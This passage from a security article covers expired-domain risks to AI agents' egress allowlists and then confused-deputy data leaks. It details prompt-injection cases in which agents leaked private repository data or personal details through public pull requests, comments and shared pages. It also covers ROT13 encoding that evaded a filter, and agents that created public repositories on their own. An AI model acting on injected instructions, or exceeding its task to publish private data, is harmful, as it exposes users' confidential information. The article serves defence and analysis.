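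### From expiry to release

A domain's owner rents it from a registrar, such as GoDaddy, which records it with the registry that runs the ending, such as Verisign for .com. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, sets the rules for generic endings such as .com and .org. Its *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires registrars to remind the owner about a month before expiry, about a week before, and again within five days after.

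On the expiry date, the registry automatically renews the domain for a year and bills the registrar. The registrar then has 45 days to delete the domain and get a refund, and the owner can usually still renew during this time. To make the lapse hard to miss, the registrar must stop the domain from working normally for at least the last eight days when the owner can renew.

If the registrar deletes the domain, a 30-day redemption period begins. The registry switches off the domain's DNS, and only the previous owner can recover it, usually for a higher fee. The domain is then in "pending delete" for five days before anyone can register it. Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle* gives the same three periods of 45, 30 and 5 days, so an abandoned domain can take up to 80 days to become available.

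Specialised companies compete to register desirable domains as soon as they become available. In *Game of Registrars*, Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues (2017) found that buyers re-registered 10% of deleted .com domains the day they were deleted. In *From Deletion to Re-Registration in Zero*, Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues (2018) found that 9.5% of deleted domains were re-registered with a delay of zero seconds.

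Registrars auction some expired domains instead of deleting them. GoDaddy lists an expired domain for auction after 26 days and transfers it to the winner after 43. The domain skips the redemption period and keeps its original creation date, so its public record looks much as it would if the old owner had renewed.

### What a monitor can read

On 28 January 2025, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) replaced WHOIS as the definitive source of registration records for generic top-level domains (ICANN, 2025). An RDAP reply normally gives the registrar, the creation and expiry dates, the name servers and status codes. The record covers the registered domain, so for an allowlist entry such as cdn.example.com, the monitor has to look up example.com.

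| Signal | What it can reveal | When | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date is near | A domain that the owner may abandon | Weeks before expiry | The owner renews late |
| Status `autoRenewPeriod` | The expiry date has passed | From the day of expiry | The owner has paid, but the registry's grace period is still running |
| Status `redemptionPeriod` or `pendingDelete` | The registrar has deleted the domain | Up to 35 days before release | The owner recovers it |
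| New creation date | Someone has registered the domain afresh | After the change of owner | An error in the record |
| New registrar | A transfer, perhaps to a new owner | After the transfer | The same owner has moved to another registrar |
| New name servers | Parking, a sale or a hijacking | From parking onwards, or after a sale | The owner has changed DNS provider |
| Alias to an unclaimed name | A subdomain that someone could take over | Before the takeover, if the check comes in time | The owner is moving the service |
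| New certificate | A new operator | Usually after the operator has control | Routine renewal |

The registry adds a year to a domain's expiry date whether or not the owner has paid, so an abandoned domain soon shows an expiry date almost a year away. The registrar Tiger Technologies explains this to its customers in *Why does the WHOIS expiration date of my domain name not match*. A contributor to *Registrar Expiration Date I-D*, a thread on ICANN's gtld-tech mailing list, wrote that the registry's date differs from the registrar's for millions of domains. A monitor should therefore save the expiry date before it passes and not treat a later date as proof of renewal.

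Status codes are clearer. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* lists several that a monitor can use besides those in the table. For example, `clientHold` means the registrar has taken the domain out of DNS, often over a legal dispute or an unpaid bill. The registrar has to remove the `clientTransferProhibited` lock before the domain can move to another registrar, so the lock's removal may give a few days' warning of a transfer.

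Registration data also contains errors. *WHOIS Right?* (2024) compared records for 55 million domains and found that 7.6% had conflicting registrar identifiers, dates or name servers. When RDAP and WHOIS differed, RDAP was correct 78% of the time. At that rate of conflict, about 15 domains on an allowlist of 200 would have conflicting records, and a monitor that switched between sources could wrongly report a change of owner. Comparing each source with its own earlier records is safer, and a second source can then confirm any change. RDAP services can also be faulty. A month before the switch to RDAP, ICANN (2024) told registries and registrars that their conformance with the RDAP specifications was "still very low".

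ICANN's rules don't cover country-code endings, which include .io and .ai. DomainTools, which sells domain data, notes that many of these registries don't support RDAP. Their expiry periods differ too, so a monitor needs separate rules for them.

A domain's new owner often replaces its name servers, which answer DNS queries for the domain. *DomainHarvester* (2024) describes a system that builds allowlists of trustworthy but rarely visited sites. The system drops any domain whose name servers changed between its last two crawls, as well as domains that used an expired certificate or showed signs of parking (usually a placeholder page with advertisements). That is reasonable for a system with plenty of other domains to choose from, but a company whose agents depend on one package host can't drop it each time the host changes DNS provider.

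The name servers' own domains also need checking, because whoever controls a name server can direct traffic for every domain that relies on it. In *Risky BIZness*, Akiwate, Savage and colleagues (2021) found that the way registrars rename name servers had let outsiders take control of 163,000 domains.

A DNS alias can create a similar problem below the registered domain. Suppose downloads.example.com is an alias for a name at a cloud hosting service. If the company cancels the hosting but leaves the alias in place, another customer of the service may be able to claim the name and receive the traffic. Security researchers call this a dangling alias. The record for example.com doesn't change, so the monitor has to follow each alias to its end and check that the final name still belongs to someone the operator trusts.

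Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public transparency logs. A new owner who wants to accept HTTPS connections usually needs a new certificate, which the monitor can find in these logs. Most new certificates are routine renewals, so a switch to a different authority deserves more attention, although honest sites switch too. The absence of a new certificate is weak evidence that the domain has not changed hands. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) studied certificates that remain in use after a domain expires and someone re-registers it, and found that revocation is an unreliable defence.

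### One domain, checked every day

Suppose example.com is on an allowlist, its registration expires on 1 March, and the owner doesn't renew it. The registrar parks expired domains after five days, as GoDaddy's *Standard domain expiration timeline* describes, and deletes them after 40. A monitor checks the domain once a day.

| Date | What the monitor finds | What happens to the entry |
|---|---|---|
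| 30 January | The expiry date is 30 days away | Flagged, still usable |
| 1 March | The expiry date moves forward a year and `autoRenewPeriod` appears | Still flagged |
| 6 March | The name servers now belong to a parking service | Suspended |
| 10 April | `redemptionPeriod` appears and DNS stops | Removed |
| 10 May | `pendingDelete` appears | No change |
| 15 May | The domain has a new creation date | Anyone who wants it back must request it as a new host |

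The monitor removes the domain from the allowlist 35 days before anyone else can register it. Agents therefore can't reach the domain even if a buyer registers it within a second of its release, too quickly for a daily check to find it unregistered.

If the registrar auctions the domain on GoDaddy's schedule instead, bidding opens on 27 March and the winner becomes the owner on 13 April. `redemptionPeriod` never appears and the creation date stays the same. A monitor that waited for that status or a new creation date would miss the sale, but this one suspended the entry on 6 March because the name servers changed soon after an expiry date. The buyer will probably set up new name servers and a working site, which could look like a late renewal by the old owner, so the monitor should not lift a suspension just because the domain works again. Someone should first confirm who owns it, using contact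 details from before the expiry.

An owner can also sell a domain with months left on the registration, so no expiry alerts the monitor, and public records often hide the owner's name for privacy. The monitor may detect a missing transfer lock, a new registrar, new name servers or a certificate from a different authority. If the buyer keeps the same registrar and name servers, it may detect nothing. Lauinger and colleagues doubted that even auction sales always leave a detectable trace in DNS.

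If someone steals the owner's registrar account, the result can look the same as a sale. *Domijn* (2026) tested the security of registrars and resellers and found that improper two-factor authentication was a key weakness. An intruder in such an account can change the name servers at any time, and a daily check could leave the allowlist entry open for almost 24 hours afterwards. A proxy that already looks up host names for the sandbox could compare the name servers every few minutes with little extra work, and leave the slower registration checks to a daily job.

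### PyPI's checks for expired domains

PyPI already runs a check like this on its users' email addresses. Anyone who buys the expired domain behind an address can receive its mail, ask PyPI to reset the account's password and perhaps publish malicious versions of the account's packages. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) reports that this happened to at least one PyPI project in 2022.

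PyPI gets its domain status data from the Status API of Domainr, a service owned by Fastly. It ran a bulk check in April 2025 and began acting on the results in early June. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI stops treating email addresses at that domain as verified and sends no password resets to them. By 18 August it had unverified more than 1,800 addresses, about 1,500 of them in the first batch.

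PyPI's announcement describes its domain checks as both daily and every 30 days, which may mean that PyPI looks each day for domains due for a check and queries each one monthly. Either interval would catch an ordinary lapse, because redemption and pending delete together last 35 days. But PyPI acts only on the redemption period, so it would probably miss a domain that the registrar had auctioned. PyPI acknowledges that it doesn't detect transfers without an expiry, and assumes that both parties to them are acting legitimately. An auction of an expired domain is a different case, because it follows an expiry and the old owner has no part in the sale.

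Wrongly flagging a domain as expired does little harm to PyPI's users. They can add a second email address in advance, as PyPI recommends, and the account otherwise keeps working. On an allowlist, the same mistake can stop an agent mid-job, so the monitor needs more than one level of response.

AI vendors that document a check of this kind are harder to find. Glean, which makes a workplace assistant, lets administrators either log or remove untrusted web addresses in an agent's answers. This policy depends on the trusted list being accurate. Customers who rely on a vendor's default allowlist should ask who checks the ownership of the listed domains, and how often.

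### Suspending entries without stopping work

Automatic suspension is easiest to justify for an expiring domain. Once the registrar has parked it or the registry has switched off its DNS, the agent can't do anything useful there, so suspending the entry breaks nothing that still worked. But if the owner later renews the domain, agents will remain blocked from a working service until someone approves it.

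With weaker signals, the right response depends on the host. If github.com changed its name servers, automatic suspension would interrupt nearly every coding agent in the company, and the change would most likely be maintenance at GitHub, so an urgent alert to a person is a better response. Suspending a small documentation site that one project uses twice a month on the same signal would disrupt little work. The operator can record which response to use for each entry when approving it, along with the domain's expiry date, registrar and name servers.

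A proxy could also refuse recently registered domains. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a system for websites that blocks such domains even when they are on the site's own allowlist. The paper cites a campaign, reported in 2022, in which criminals re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading code from the service, and the criminals used this to steal card details. This rule needs no record of the domain's past, but it also blocks new services, and an auctioned domain passes because its creation date is old.

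Operators can also reduce the number of domains they have to monitor. The image list that Noma examined had 22 entries, and four had names ending in "-dev", which suggests they were for development. Removing entries that no agent has used for three months would remove many forgotten domains before they lapse, but also some that agents need for rare tasks.

Entries can expire by default, say after 90 days, unless someone renews them. This requires no registration data, and it works for country-code domains too. But it doesn't detect a sale, so someone who buys the domain just after a review could have almost three months of access. If reviewers have to renew hundreds of entries at once, they may approve them all without checking them. Setting each entry to lapse on the date the domain's registration expires, as recorded at approval, would spread out the reviews and schedule each one for when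 the domain is most likely to be abandoned.

A company could go further and allow only domains it owns, by hosting its own copies of packages and documentation. It would then get the registrar's renewal reminders itself, and it could register a domain for up to ten years. But it would have to keep the copies current, and agents could use only what it had copied. It would also still need to monitor its domains, since the expired my-salesforce-cms.com was Salesforce's own. A company that retires a domain should first delete it from every allowlist, or else keep renewing it.

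### Changes that registration data doesn't show

If an attacker breaks into an approved website, the domain's owner, registrar, name servers and certificate can all stay the same. The monitor would report a healthy domain while the site collected the agent's data. The same is true if someone buys the company that owns the domain and changes how it uses the data it receives.

Registration data cannot distinguish one customer from another on a shared hosting domain. Salesforce's image allowlist also included *.amazonaws.com, so an attacker could probably have skipped the $5 domain purchase and pointed the image at their own Amazon storage bucket. A registration check would have found nothing wrong, because amazonaws.com was still properly registered to Amazon.

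## What can still leak when host, path and account are all correct?

Hidden instructions can make the agent misuse the user's own credential, the only one the proxy accepts, even when every control described so far works. Those controls have the proxy read each request, allow only the methods and paths the task needs, refuse foreign credentials, and check redirects and domain owners.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The program has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority misleads the program into using it for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics. The company's billing records were in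 the same directory. When one customer chose the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write there.

Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters" and could not indicate whose authority it was using for each write. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. Customers would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no customer had one for the billing records.

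An agent is easier to mislead than a compiler because it can adopt a whole plan from untrusted text, while the compiler took only a file name. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents too, but most agents use a credential that grants far more access than the current task requires.

### A pull request anyone could read

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how much damage such a credential can do. In the demonstration, the user had a public repository with a Pacman game and several private repositories. Claude Desktop was connected to all of them through GitHub's MCP server, which let the agent read and change them with the user's access.

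Anyone on GitHub can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers opened one containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it followed the instructions, read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request to the Pacman game. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

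An egress proxy would have allowed that last request. It went to GitHub, used the normal method and path for a pull request, carried the user's own credential, and named the repository the user had asked about. Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool* points out that a list of approved tools would also have allowed it, because the user had approved every tool involved. Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem alone.

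In *GitLost*, Levi showed that a similar attack worked in 2026 on a newer product, GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which start an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue, could read the organisation's other repositories, and replied with a public comment. An outsider only had to open an issue and wait, and the agent posted the contents of a private file. According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, Levi's company, Noma, proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation because it saw no way to fix the problem in code, and GitHub had not added the warning when the article was written.

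Attackers have tried this outside demonstrations. Microsoft (2026) reports injection attempts in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors, including instructions hidden from readers in HTML comments.

An agent can also publish private data without an attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, found more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories, from developers at over 300 organisations. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that developers had asked for before-and-after screenshots, but GitHub's command-line tool could not attach pictures to a pull request, so the agents created public repositories for the pictures and linked to them. A policy that allowed only the operations a task needs would have prevented this, since few coding tasks require a new public repository.

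### Shared pages, searches and counters

An agent can leak private data without making it public, by writing it to a page that an attacker can read. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, using agents that looked after personal information. In one scenario, a man's ex-wife created a shared page in Notion, a document service, and invited another person's agent to add professional notes. The agent wrote about the man's mental health, which it was supposed to keep private. The request contained no hidden instructions and looked like ordinary collaboration.

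In another test, the attacker mixed true and false records on their own page and asked the agent to clean it up. The agent refused to delete the true records, which revealed them without the agent writing anything private. The agents had instructions to verify identities and get consent before sharing. These two attacks and a third, which made the request in one channel and collected the answer in another, still extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items. Older attacks had extracted at most 3%.

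The account was correct in each case because the agent wrote with its own access. A page ownership rule, like AWS's rule for storage buckets, could block writes to pages the attacker owns. It would not block writes to a page that the user owns and has shared with the attacker.

Searches can also leak data, because a query can contain any text. If the search company is honest, it receives the private data but the attacker normally doesn't. The risk grows when a search tool passes queries on to many outside sources, because an attacker may run one of them. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) showed that an agent could disguise stored user information as such a query. The attacker had secretly trained the agent's model to do this, so the study is not evidence about prompt injection. Zhang and Pei note that a strict list of permitted sources reduces the exposure.

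Logs and counters can carry data even when the agent writes nothing. For example, npm publishes download counts, so an agent that downloaded an attacker's package 427 times would pass on roughly that number. Other downloads would make the count less exact, and the method is far too slow for a large document, but it might work for a short code. Tracebit, a security company, found that requests AWS refused could still carry data into an attacker's audit log, until AWS changed its logging on 10 September 2024. If the sandbox's own proxy refuses the request, this can't happen because the service never receives it.

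Images can also carry data out, as in the attack on Agentforce. GitHub fixed CamoLeak, a flaw made public in October 2025, by turning off images in Copilot Chat, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*.

### What account binding still changes

The GitLost attacker didn't need a key, so an account check would not have slowed the attack. Binding the sandbox to the user's account is therefore only a partial defense on a service where people can publish. If an attacker's own key no longer works, they can ask the agent to post the data in a public comment instead.

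Binding is much more effective on a service where users can't publish content. A file uploaded to Anthropic's API with the user's credential stays in the user's workspace, and if the proxy also blocks server-side fetch, an outsider has no obvious way to read it. Together, these checks block the route that Rehberger and PromptArmor used, which let an attacker collect whole files in an account the user would never see.

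A leak through the user's own account is easier to notice and investigate. The owner of the Pacman repository could see the pull request and delete it, though perhaps not before someone had copied it. GitHub records which accounts opened the pull request and posted the malicious issue. The proxy's log can link the request to a session. simedw accepts that data can still leave through permitted destinations, but values having one place to set the rules and trace what happened.

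Someone still has to look at the record. Glow found that 93% of the exposed screenshots were in repositories under employees' personal usernames, so companies that checked only their own GitHub organisations missed them.

### Limiting what one session can do

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the Pacman leak to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them would have stopped the attack. The table compares measures that remove at least one with measures that leave all three in place. It covers the case where the malicious instructions came from an issue filed by an outsider.

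| Remedy | Public pull request | Search query containing private text | Ordinary work it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for public repositories only | Stopped | Stopped | Tasks that need public and private code together |
| Hiding outsiders' text | Stopped | Stopped | Sorting bug reports, detecting spam |
| Read-only token | Stopped | Not stopped | Submitting fixes, answering issues |
| Approval before publishing | Stopped if the reviewer notices | Not stopped | Unattended runs |
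| Content inspection | Stopped if it contains a recognisable secret | Stopped if it contains a recognisable secret | Sending text that resembles a secret |
| Data-flow tracking | Stopped | Stopped if the rules cover the search service | Public writing after the agent has read private data |

Separate credentials are the closest match to Hardy's remedy. Formal's *Pulling on the thread of MCP risks* explains that if the token had covered only public repositories, the agent's attempt to read the private ones would have failed. The private code must also be absent from the sandbox, because an agent doesn't need a token to read a folder the user has copied there. Formal adds that permissions can only be as fine-grained as the service allows.

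Invariant Labs, which sells software that enforces such rules, prefers a rule that restricts the agent to one repository per session. After a call that names one repository, the rule blocks any later call that names a different one. The user can keep a broad token and choose a different repository for each session. But the rule covers only the tools listed in it, and it would also stop a developer's agent from copying a fix from one repository to another.

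GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which would have prevented the pull request. In December 2025, GitHub also introduced Lockdown mode, which hides public content from the agent unless its author can push to the repository (GitHub, 2025). With Lockdown mode on, the agent would have received an error instead of the malicious issue. Aikido later found that versions of the server up to 1.0.2 could misjudge who had push access, and version 1.0.3 fixed this.

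Lockdown is hard to use when a workflow's job is to handle messages from outsiders. GitHub lists issue triage, spam detection and public dashboards among the workflows that may need it off. Lockdown also would not have stopped the screenshot leaks, because the instructions that led to them came from the developers.

### Asking before publishing

Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of each tool call by default. According to DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers believed that careful review would have prevented the leak, but that many users may choose to always allow the agent's actions.

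A prompt that appears only before the agent publishes something should get more attention because it is rarer. However, Anthropic's test of permission prompts covered ordinary commands, and there seems to be no comparable test of prompts used only for publishing. The prompt would also have to show the full text and who could read it, because "Create a pull request in pacman" looks harmless even if the pull request includes the user's salary.

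The approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to one exact call, so the agent can't change the text afterwards or reuse the approval. This still requires a reviewer, so a workflow like the one in GitLost, which exists to answer issues automatically, would have to wait for someone to read each reply.

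### Inspecting the content

Content inspection checks what the agent is about to send for private data. GitHub added such a check to its remote MCP server in August 2025 (GitHub, 2025). If a call involving a public repository contains an exposed secret, such as a key or token, GitHub blocks the call, though the user can usually override the block. GitHub now also applies the check to private repositories covered by its Advanced Security product.

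GitHub warns that the check for keys won't stop leaks of other data. It would probably have let the Pacman pull request through, since a salary and a plan to move abroad don't look like keys. Heaton notes that the usual scanners also don't read pictures, so they missed the screenshots.

An agent can also disguise a secret by encoding it. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave a GPT-4o agent a fake secret and had it summarise a page with hidden instructions to send the secret out in various encodings. The agent leaked it in 56.7% of trials without a filter and in 50% with a filter that looked for the exact text. A filter that first reversed several common encodings stopped all of those attacks. But secrets encoded with ROT13, a simple letter substitution which the filter did not reverse, got through in every trial.

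GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might refuse the instructions more often, but the filter would still be no better at recognising an unfamiliar encoding. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, because the fake secret was a string that would never appear in normal text. False alarms would be much harder to avoid with a filter for salaries or unreleased product names.

Rahman and Kim had more success with a list of allowed destinations, which blocked every attack. Such a list wouldn't have stopped the Pacman leak, because the destination was a repository the agent was supposed to use. Their other successful defence split the agent into a planner, which held the secret and chose the actions without seeing the page, and a reader, which saw the page but not the secret. None of their 80 attacks with reworded instructions succeeded against the split agent, and it still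 produced a good summary in nine of ten ordinary runs. Summarising is an easy case because the plan doesn't depend on what the page contains, whereas an agent that fixes bugs has to read an issue before it can decide what to do.

### Tracking where data came from

A system can instead record where the agent's data came from and restrict where it may go, without recognising the data. An egress proxy can do a crude version of this because it adds the credential each time the agent fetches a private repository. It can then mark the session as containing private code and refuse any later write to a public repository. If the user has put private files in the sandbox, the proxy should treat the session as private from the start.

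Information-flow control is the general form of this method. *APPA* attaches a label (R, t) to the agent's session, where R is the set of people allowed to read its data and t is how far the system trusts that data. When the agent takes in data labelled (R′, t′), the session's label becomes (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)). Only people allowed to read both the existing and the new data remain in R, and the lower trust level applies.

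In the Pacman case, the session would start as trusted and readable by everyone. Reading the stranger's issue would lower the trust level, and reading the private repositories would limit the readers to the user. Everyone can read a pull request in a public repository, so the system would refuse it, however the agent had encoded or reworded the data.

Because the label never widens again, an agent that has read one private file could not even post "Thanks, fixed" on the public issue. *APPA* therefore lets the agent open a temporary branch, a separate copy of the session that reads the sensitive material and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list. It cannot return free text. A yes or no can still disclose something, so whoever sets up the system has to decide which answers may be made public.

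Kravchenko and colleagues tested the system on existing security tasks and on simulated office work, with three models. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The agents completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of the security tasks, depending on the model and prompt, and between 87% and 91% of the office tasks. With an open policy, agents completed 90% to 92.5% of the office tasks, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks succeeded.

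Task completion depended mostly on the system giving agents another way to proceed after a refusal. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three models, office task completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without temporary branches, and to 35% when the system stopped suggesting permitted alternatives. These results come from only 44 task designs, repeated many times, with policies written for the tests. A company would have to write its own policies, and a mistake in one could let data through.

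FlowSeal, a system by Shim and colleagues, labels sensitive records by source and checks every write or share outside the agent's conversation. When necessary, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records to help catch paraphrases. FlowSeal reduced leaks through the shared page from 52.2% to 0.5%. In a test with real Gmail and Notion connections, it reduced the leak rate of the record-cleaning attack from 34.7% to zero. With FlowSeal, agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative defence. The tests did not include prompt injection, which Shim and colleagues left to other defences.

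Labels also spread when several agents work together. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this without a language model. It measures the share of tool calls that bring in sensitive data or run after an agent has received some, since a strict policy might block those calls. In one test, five agents split tasks of 20 calls, four of which were sensitive. Sending all messages through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points over an ideal arrangement in which agents contacted each other directly.

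Adding agents reduced the spread, but in some arrangements the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement eliminated the problem, so Gregory and colleagues concluded that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels. For example, if a pull request draws on private code, a developer could read the request before it becomes public.
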